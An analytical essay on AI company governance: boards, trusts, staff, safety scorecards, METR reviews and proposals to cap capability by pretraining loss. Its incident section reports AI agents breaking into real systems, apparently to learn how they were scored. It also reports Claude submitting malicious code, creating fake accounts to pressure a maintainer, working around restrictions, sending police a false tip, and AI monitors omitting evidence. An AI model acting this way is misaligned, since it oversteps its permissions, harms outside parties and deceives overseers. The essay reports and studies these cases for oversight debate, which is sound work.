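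OpenAI put these powers into a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, and Delaware's attorney general also reviewed the restructuring. The two officials had leverage because states supervise charities' assets and OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, began as a charity. The undertakings also require OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security, whereas Anthropic's directors have to weigh profit in every decision.

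In the hypothetical case, Altman or someone he designated would decide first, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group. The committee could then block the launch without waiting for the company's board to vote or showing that anyone had broken a rule.

It is less clear that the committee would do so. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined it in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. With Kolter and Christiano, OpenAI's foundation appears to have more technical knowledge of AI safety than Anthropic's Trust.

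Fried is more sceptical. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that Altman had selected the current board. He also said that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. He was less worried that OpenAI had removed "safely" from its mission statement, because the foundation keeps its veto over safety. He is right that a veto in a legal document matters more than a word in a mission statement, though an amendment could weaken the veto too.

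### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind has no trust or foundation above it. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never publicly named the members. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks.

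An internal body at Google applies the Frontier Safety Framework, but its members work for the company whose product they are judging. They answer to Alphabet's managers and a board with ordinary duties to shareholders. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of shareholder votes, which gives Alphabet's leaders some protection from impatient investors.

DeepMind has one advantage, because Alphabet's advertising income means it could lose six weeks of sales from one model without much harm. But nobody outside its management has a special duty to demand caution.

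| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first decides whether safeguards are adequate? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designated alternative | An internal governance body |
| Who can overrule that decision? | The board, and the Trust if marginal risk is a major part of the case | The foundation's safety committee, and the board | Alphabet's management and board |
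| Who chooses the directors? | The Trust and the founders choose three each, and both must accept the seventh | The foundation | Shareholders, with Page and Brin holding most of the votes |
| How should the board treat profit in a safety decision? | Weigh it against the public interest | Ignore it | Consider it, with wide discretion |
| Which outsiders can go to court? | Shareholders | State attorneys general, over the undertakings | Shareholders |

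### Can staff act as a check?

Employees often learn of a problem before directors do, and the best researchers are hard to replace. Employees can object, report a breach of the rules, refuse to do the work or leave.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September 2026 and warned that the company was reckless to keep developing advanced AI. On the day Anthropic listed on the stock market, Coxon spoke outside its headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. The resignation made headlines around the world but didn't stop the work or the share sale. A resignation also removes a worried person from the company, which may matter at Anthropic, where former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

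Anthropic staff can also object by reporting breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The company forbids retaliation for these reports, and in early 2026 it added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something breaks the rules. But the new version of the policy contains fewer firm requirements than the old one, so employees may think a decision is dangerous and still have no breach to report.

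A dispute over confidentiality can become a dispute over safety. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three deny this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, the outside evaluator, was part of the job, and that the company had objected to how this was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

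Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company needs to protect secrets, including details that would help someone steal or misuse a model. But evaluators need sensitive information to do their work, and if the confidentiality rule is vague, managers can decide afterwards which conversations were acceptable. Even if OpenAI acted properly, its remaining researchers may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

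Some contracts have discouraged criticism more directly. In 2024, reporters revealed that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to disparage the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from those promises. Anthropic then admitted that some of its own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. In October 2024, it promised in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

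Owning shares can discourage employees from criticizing their company even if no contract clause forbids it. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, an average of nearly $44 million each. If that total includes the founders' shares, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. Early employees surely hold much more than recent ones. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day, so most of their wealth still depends on the share price.

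A 5% fall in the share price would cost an employee with $10 million in shares $500,000. That gives employees a personal reason to read ambiguous test results hopefully, even if they wouldn't necessarily put the world at risk knowingly for money. Wealth can also make it easier to put safety first, since an employee with several million dollars in the bank can afford to resign.

### What happened at OpenAI in 2023

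Staff can also use their power against the people meant to guard a company's mission. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had full legal authority and no duty to maximise profit, but within days nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Many also had money at stake, because they expected to sell shares in a deal valuing the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

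Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, to protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that the company would not renew the licence of the business that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts, lawsuits and withdrawals by state pension funds followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli business permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent.

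In both cases, people with a mission used a power in a way that seriously harmed other people's interests. Those people responded by using their own powers, such as resigning or selling part of the business, and the mission ended up worse off. Fried says of OpenAI that "overall safety has been harmed by the guardians' attempt to increase safety", because Altman stayed while the directors and several researchers who cared most about safety left.

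Two cases are weak support for a general rule, and the OpenAI example is less clear than Fried suggests. An independent review found that the board acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about AI safety. The directors also explained their decision poorly, and staff might have reacted differently if the board had published evidence of a specific danger. The outcome should also be compared with what would have happened if the board had done nothing, in which case Altman would have stayed too.

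The episode does show that legal control over a company is weak when the company's value lies in people who can quit. Fried thinks an investors' kill switch helps because guardians who fear removal will push gently and back off when investors strongly object. That could prevent another collapse, but investors are likely to object most when caution is most expensive, so a guardian who always backs off then offers little protection in the cases that matter most.

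The need for investment can also gradually weaken a company's governance structure. OpenAI limited investors' returns when it first took their money, but it reportedly removed those limits when it restructured (Weiss, 2026). Critics warned that the early restructuring plans would eliminate most of the protections for its charitable purpose. Aprill thinks the final settlement protects the mission better than those plans did, so regulators can slow or partly reverse the weakening. But a developer that needs hundreds of billions of dollars for computing will keep going back to investors, who can ask for new terms each time.

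### Does founder control protect safety?

Anthropic's answer to this pressure is to give its founders extra voting power. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that this was meant to help insulate the company's leaders from outside shareholders. A fund that thinks Amodei is wasting money by delaying a model can sell its shares, but it cannot replace him. The founders also probably understand the company's purpose better than investors who bought its shares for a quick profit.

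Investors often accept founder control. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that technology companies with more than one class of share have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This suggests founder control need not deter investors, though it may only mean that the most promising companies can insist on it. The figures measure returns to shareholders and not safety.

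The votes protect Anthropic from one kind of pressure, but they can't stop the share price from falling if the company delays a model. A lower share price makes employees poorer, stock less useful for recruiting and new funding more expensive. The company also has to pay its computing bills, whoever controls the votes.

Founder control also makes a company only as careful as its founders. Alphabet's founders held most of the votes when Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told The Verge that Anthropic's founders and the Trust hold the real power, so people must either trust them to balance society's interests or not (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*). Founders and employees both own a great deal of stock, and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School warned on NPR that they could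 ally against the trustees and neutralise their control in a dispute over whether to hold back a powerful model for a couple of months.

Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. A founder with a $20 billion stake would keep $4 billion and give away $16 billion. The pledge makes greed a weaker explanation for a risky decision, but the founders still have an interest in a high share price. A founder who expects the $16 billion to save many lives may want the price to rise at least as much as someone who wants to spend the money on themselves.

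The protection is also temporary, because the founders' special share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The Trust's share has no end date, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that. Outside shareholders would also gain a real vote on the directors whom the Trust doesn't elect, so the trustees would take charge just as the company lost its protection from market pressure.

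## How well do companies keep their safety commitments?

Founders and trustees can decide what a company promises, but its staff have to carry it out. Researchers outside the companies have tried to measure the results in three large assessments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that companies had kept their promises to the US government. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the promises in companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades both documents and behaviour.

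| | White House pledges | Safety frameworks | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
| What they judged | What companies had disclosed about their conduct | What companies had promised in writing | Some of each |
| Sample | 16 companies | 12 frameworks | 9 companies |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria | 37 indicators, graded by seven experts |
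| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ (2.66 out of 4.3) |
| Middle | Average of 53% | Median of 18% | Z.ai, D- (0.88) |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F (0.33) |

OpenAI's 83% and Anthropic's 34% come from tests of different things, and the test behind Anthropic's score was much harder, so the scores are not comparable across columns.

### The White House pledges

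In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included letting outsiders look for dangers in their models, protecting the model weights, helping people recognise AI-generated content and reporting what their models could and couldn't do.

Wang and colleagues split these commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions about whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They then searched for documents each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met, and no point if the researchers found no evidence.

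OpenAI scored 25 of the 30 points and Apple scored four, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which each scored at least 60%. They were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned some points, and the other 11 companies scored zero. Those zeros are weak evidence of poor security, because describing defences can help thieves, and some of the companies hardly developed models at all.

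Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept promises without publishing any proof. They also ignored leaks and news reports, so each company controlled all the evidence about itself. A developer with excellent but secret safeguards would score zero, and one that neglected a safeguard after describing it in a blog post could keep its point. The study therefore measures what companies disclose more than what they do. The researchers blame the design of the pledges, which included no way to check compliance, and suggest that companies report after six months what they have done and whether they would have done it anyway.

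### What do the frameworks commit companies to?

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, compared the text of each company's framework with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but did not check whether companies follow their frameworks. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

The paper accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young field. To see what was already feasible, it combined the best scores any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all these practices would score 54%, so even Anthropic could have gained 20 points by adopting practices that other companies already used.

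The biggest gap was in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that copied the best existing practices would have scored 75%, but the median company scored 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits, and most scored zero on having a senior executive in charge of risk, where Anthropic scored 75%. Companies have less excuse for these gaps than for gaps in the science, because other industries worked out long ago how to audit themselves.

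Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. The frameworks used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" but gave no way to measure them. A hypothetical measurable limit would be a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Outsiders could argue about whether that limit was too high and notice if the company later raised it.

Vague wording also makes promises easier to keep. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. A company that says it may consider a pause keeps its word whether or not it pauses, so counting only broken promises would favour companies that had promised almost nothing.

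The SaferAI scores have the opposite weakness, since a company can earn a high mark for a policy it ignores. The researchers acknowledge this. They also say that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involved subjective judgement. The 34% score is out of date, because Anthropic replaced the policy behind it two months later.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

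The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence up to June 3 and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded the areas they knew best. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

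| Area | What it mainly covers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests that companies and outsiders ran | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | Models' safety scores, incidents, privacy, military use | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | Published policies | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | Plans, research and internal controls | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance | Legal structure and protection for whistleblowers | B | C | C- |
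| Information sharing | Disclosure and positions on regulation | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Meta came fourth with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The reviewers found that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own as their models approached danger thresholds. This is partly because some other companies had no such pledges to weaken. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not even published frameworks. But the finding still counts against the idea that companies that care more about safety make more durable promises. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed frameworks getting weaker without clear explanations. A simple compliance check would miss such changes if a company rewrote a rule before it applied, because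 the company would never technically have broken it.

Some commitments are hard even for the company to check. The reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab. The institute also recounts that Amodei was asked about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. If he didn't know, his assurance depended on the military's account of who made that decision.

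Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports an objection from Mistral, which publishes its models' weights so that customers can adapt them and add their own controls. Mistral said the index penalises this approach, and that it is also risky for a few companies to decide in secret what is safe for everyone. The objection is fair for indicators such as stopping customers from removing safeguards, which a company can hardly do once it has published the weights. But a company that publishes weights can still test for dangerous abilities first and explain its safety policy, and both matter more because nobody can recall the weights later.

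Axios also notes that the institute has long wanted aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its fears. Those views could lower all the grades without changing the ranking much. They could also help Anthropic, because companies score higher on one indicator if their leaders publicly acknowledge extreme risks, as Amodei does.

The institute says it has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just discloses too little about them. Resolving either uncertainty requires someone with access to the company's internal information.

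### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has had more of this access than most outsiders. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the danger from AI agents working inside the companies. METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk assessments.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers say the company's comments changed none of their conclusions.

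Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

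So Anthropic may have reached the right answer by an unreliable method. The models' limited ability is also only a temporary reassurance, since the company's business depends on making them more capable. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the same risk report revealed that staff were already heavily using an unreleased model noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Anthropic acknowledges some of the weaknesses in its argument, including that its models may be better at acting covertly, or may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

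METR had reached a similar verdict in the spring about Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". METR later published an updated review in anticipation of changes to the report, so outside criticism probably improved the report. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

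In all three reviews, METR thought Anthropic's assessment was more reassuring than the evidence justified. Three is a small sample, and reviewers look for flaws. But one would expect this pattern when a company judges its own products, even if everyone involved is honest.

### How independent is METR?

Anthropic has since given METR more access. On October 15, it announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company computers and office space (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

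A company can remove confidential details from an outside assessment before it is published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

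That is a reasonable safety concern, and acting on it also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets. Readers get a better-informed verdict than before but cannot check much of the evidence for it. Even with access, METR could not settle the matter, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and METR's staff are too close to the people they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

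METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic, which suggests that these ties have not silenced it. The complaint that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because it can publish an unfavourable verdict but cannot delay a model's release. Its influence depends on whether managers, customers or governments act on what it publishes.

### What the 2026 incidents revealed

The summer's break-ins tested companies' safeguards in a way that no scoring system had. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had promised that its models would never attack a real system, but their case for continuing to build such models depends on being able to contain and monitor them.

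Containment and monitoring both failed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises an investigation by the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, which estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI was scoring the agents.

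The investigators made some of their most important findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data, so even an outside inquiry depends on what the company hands over. They also used AI agents to help analyse the records, and the agents repeatedly left out evidence and stated mistakes too confidently. Companies that plan to use AI to monitor AI could have the same problem. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) notes that OpenAI and the investigators both published detailed reports.

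Anthropic's first count of its own incidents was too low. On July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth, from January, which staff discovered in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage, and found nothing else as serious.

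In all four cases, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test had mistakenly connected Claude to the real internet. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, deliberately turned on internet access for its test of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute found that the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

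Anthropic's explanations of the break-ins were inconsistent. According to a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the break-ins resulted from the faulty setup and were not evidence of misaligned goals, then later walked the letter back. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, blames both poor security and faults in Claude, which had reasoned its way to convenient conclusions and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

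On October 9, Anthropic reported that during tests and internal use, Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune and The Business Times reported that in one case Claude had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, who objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

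These incidents mostly happened in tests with safeguards against hacking switched off, so they don't show that the filters on Anthropic's public models failed. A separate disclosure in August comes closer to showing such a failure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's commentary, notes that the company had discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from those weapons. The Future of Life Institute's experts had graded the company in June without knowing about the gap. Their index lists Anthropic's classifiers among the industry's constructive attempts to address existential risk, but the experts judged those attempts "entirely inadequate".

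Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other admissions from the company's risk report. In one case, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources and nobody was monitoring them. In another, Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during an important training run. Mowshowitz credits the company for revealing lapses it could have kept quiet.

### Better conduct or better paperwork?

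The companies that talk most about safety get better marks than the rest. On the Future of Life Institute's scale, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average about 2.3, or C+, while the other six average about 0.75, or D-. The gap extends beyond paperwork to risk assessment, which covers tests that companies actually ran or allowed. All three leaders got C+ in that category, and none of the others got more than D+. Money may explain some of this, since trials and outside testing are expensive and the three leaders are among the richest developers.

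Anthropic's lead over its two main rivals has more to do with documents. Converting the letter grades back into numbers gives a rough comparison.

| Average grade | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks, governance and information sharing | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Risk assessment and current harms | 2.5 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

Anthropic scores about 0.7 points higher than OpenAI in the areas that mostly reward policies, structure and disclosure, but only about 0.35 points higher in those that mostly reward testing and results. The division is imperfect, because the governance area includes how companies have treated whistleblowers and the current harms area includes policies on military use. Still, the scores suggest that Anthropic's apparent lead is about half as large when the experts assess what companies did.

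Amodei thinks such comparisons should give more weight to the sacrifices companies make for safety. In his reply to Calvin, as Mowshowitz summarises it, he accepts that Anthropic handled the letter to Congress badly but argues that its sacrifices for safety in the past year far outweigh the items on Calvin's list. He is right that none of the three scoring systems measures how much revenue a company gave up, so a decision like delaying Mythos counts for little. He also defends Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework" as necessary for flexibility. Calvin objects that it is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding rules on models that Anthropic uses internally, where several of the year's failures occurred.

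Companies deserve some credit for disclosing incidents, because doing so exposes them to criticism that secretive rivals avoid. Anthropic now has a longer public list of incidents than most developers, partly because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found. A developer that never searched its records would appear to have fewer incidents. Counting known incidents is therefore a poor way to rank companies unless outsiders can run the same search at each of them.

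## Could rival companies slow down together?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, arguing that a company that stops alone only hands the lead to less careful rivals. If that is right, the leading companies should want to slow down together, and since July 2026 many of the people who run them have said they do. By early December they had published essays, charts and a petition, but no two companies had announced a shared limit on how capable their next models could be.

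### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing here means slowing, but not halting, the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work can keep up. The signatories wrote that leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve faster than people can understand or control it. They added that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone (text reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to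 prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*).

The statement's signatories asked only for the means to slow down. The statement sets no limit or date, so it doesn't require them to do anything differently.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. So did Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, calling it reckless, and Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324 signatories, including Sutskever.

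OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the staff petition, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, which came three months later, as committing the company to take only one step on its own, admitting embedded evaluators (outsiders with access like an employee's). The delays Amodei announced in November went further, but Anthropic adopted them voluntarily and can end them at any time.

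Embedded evaluators were the first step of a plan that Amodei published in September. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

On September 29, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee all of it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the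 accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord is voluntary and doesn't restrict what anyone may build.

### OpenAI's proposal for a moving limit

OpenAI came closer to proposing an actual limit in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed on November 30. The document calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved.

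The reason for having shared limits even if safety research goes well is that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). But OpenAI also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so it is proposing a limit that rises over time rather than a halt.

A ceiling needs a unit of measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. It is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

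perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave them 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 has a lower perplexity, about 2.5. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which falls from 1.39 to 0.92 in this example.

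Pachocki proposed that companies adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He gave no numbers, so these are invented. Companies whose best models have a loss of 0.80 might agree not to go below 0.75 until their monitoring catches 99 out of 100 planted acts of sabotage. Meanwhile, they could keep selling their existing models and train new ones down to 0.75. Once the monitoring passed the test, the limit would drop to 0.70, and the monitoring would have to pass a harder test before the limit dropped again.

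The time this gives companies depends on how fast loss is falling. Pachocki published the loss (log-perplexity) of 13 OpenAI models, measured on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, discusses the trend. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the older pace, companies would take more than two years to get from 0.80 to 0.75, which is a long time to improve monitoring before the limit constrains them. At the recent pace, it would take less than four months.

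The acceleration may be partly due to how it was measured. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and that the philosopher Toby Ord is suspicious of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts, however, that a measurement problem explains the curve.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, Kaplan published the company's own loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he gave three reasons why loss is a poor basis for a limit.

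The most serious problem with using loss to compare models is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, an index of general capability that Anthropic uses. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models show a wider spread.

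| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have allowed o3 and banned GPT-4.5, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. These are older models, and pretraining has mattered more since early 2026, but a company that reached the limit would have a strong reason to go back to improving its models by means other than pretraining.

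Kaplan's second worry is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress. Rewarding a model for results can teach it to get the reward by cheating, and OpenAI's agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how they were being scored.

His remaining objection is that a company can shift a model's perplexity by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example. A model that never produces the letter "Z" gives zero probability to any token containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, and it could still be extremely capable. Anyone would notice that trick, but detecting subtler ones would require technical auditors who can read the training code and data.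 It may sometimes be unclear whether a new training method counts as cheating.

Larsen and colleagues also worry that, while they waited, companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then jump ahead immediately. Anthropic raised a similar problem, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods too, which is much harder to check than the loss of a finished model.

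They still favour Pachocki's limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. Most of the objections show that the limit is incomplete, but an incomplete limit can still slow companies down while they improve it. This seems right as long as companies don't use a loss limit as a reason to reject better ones.

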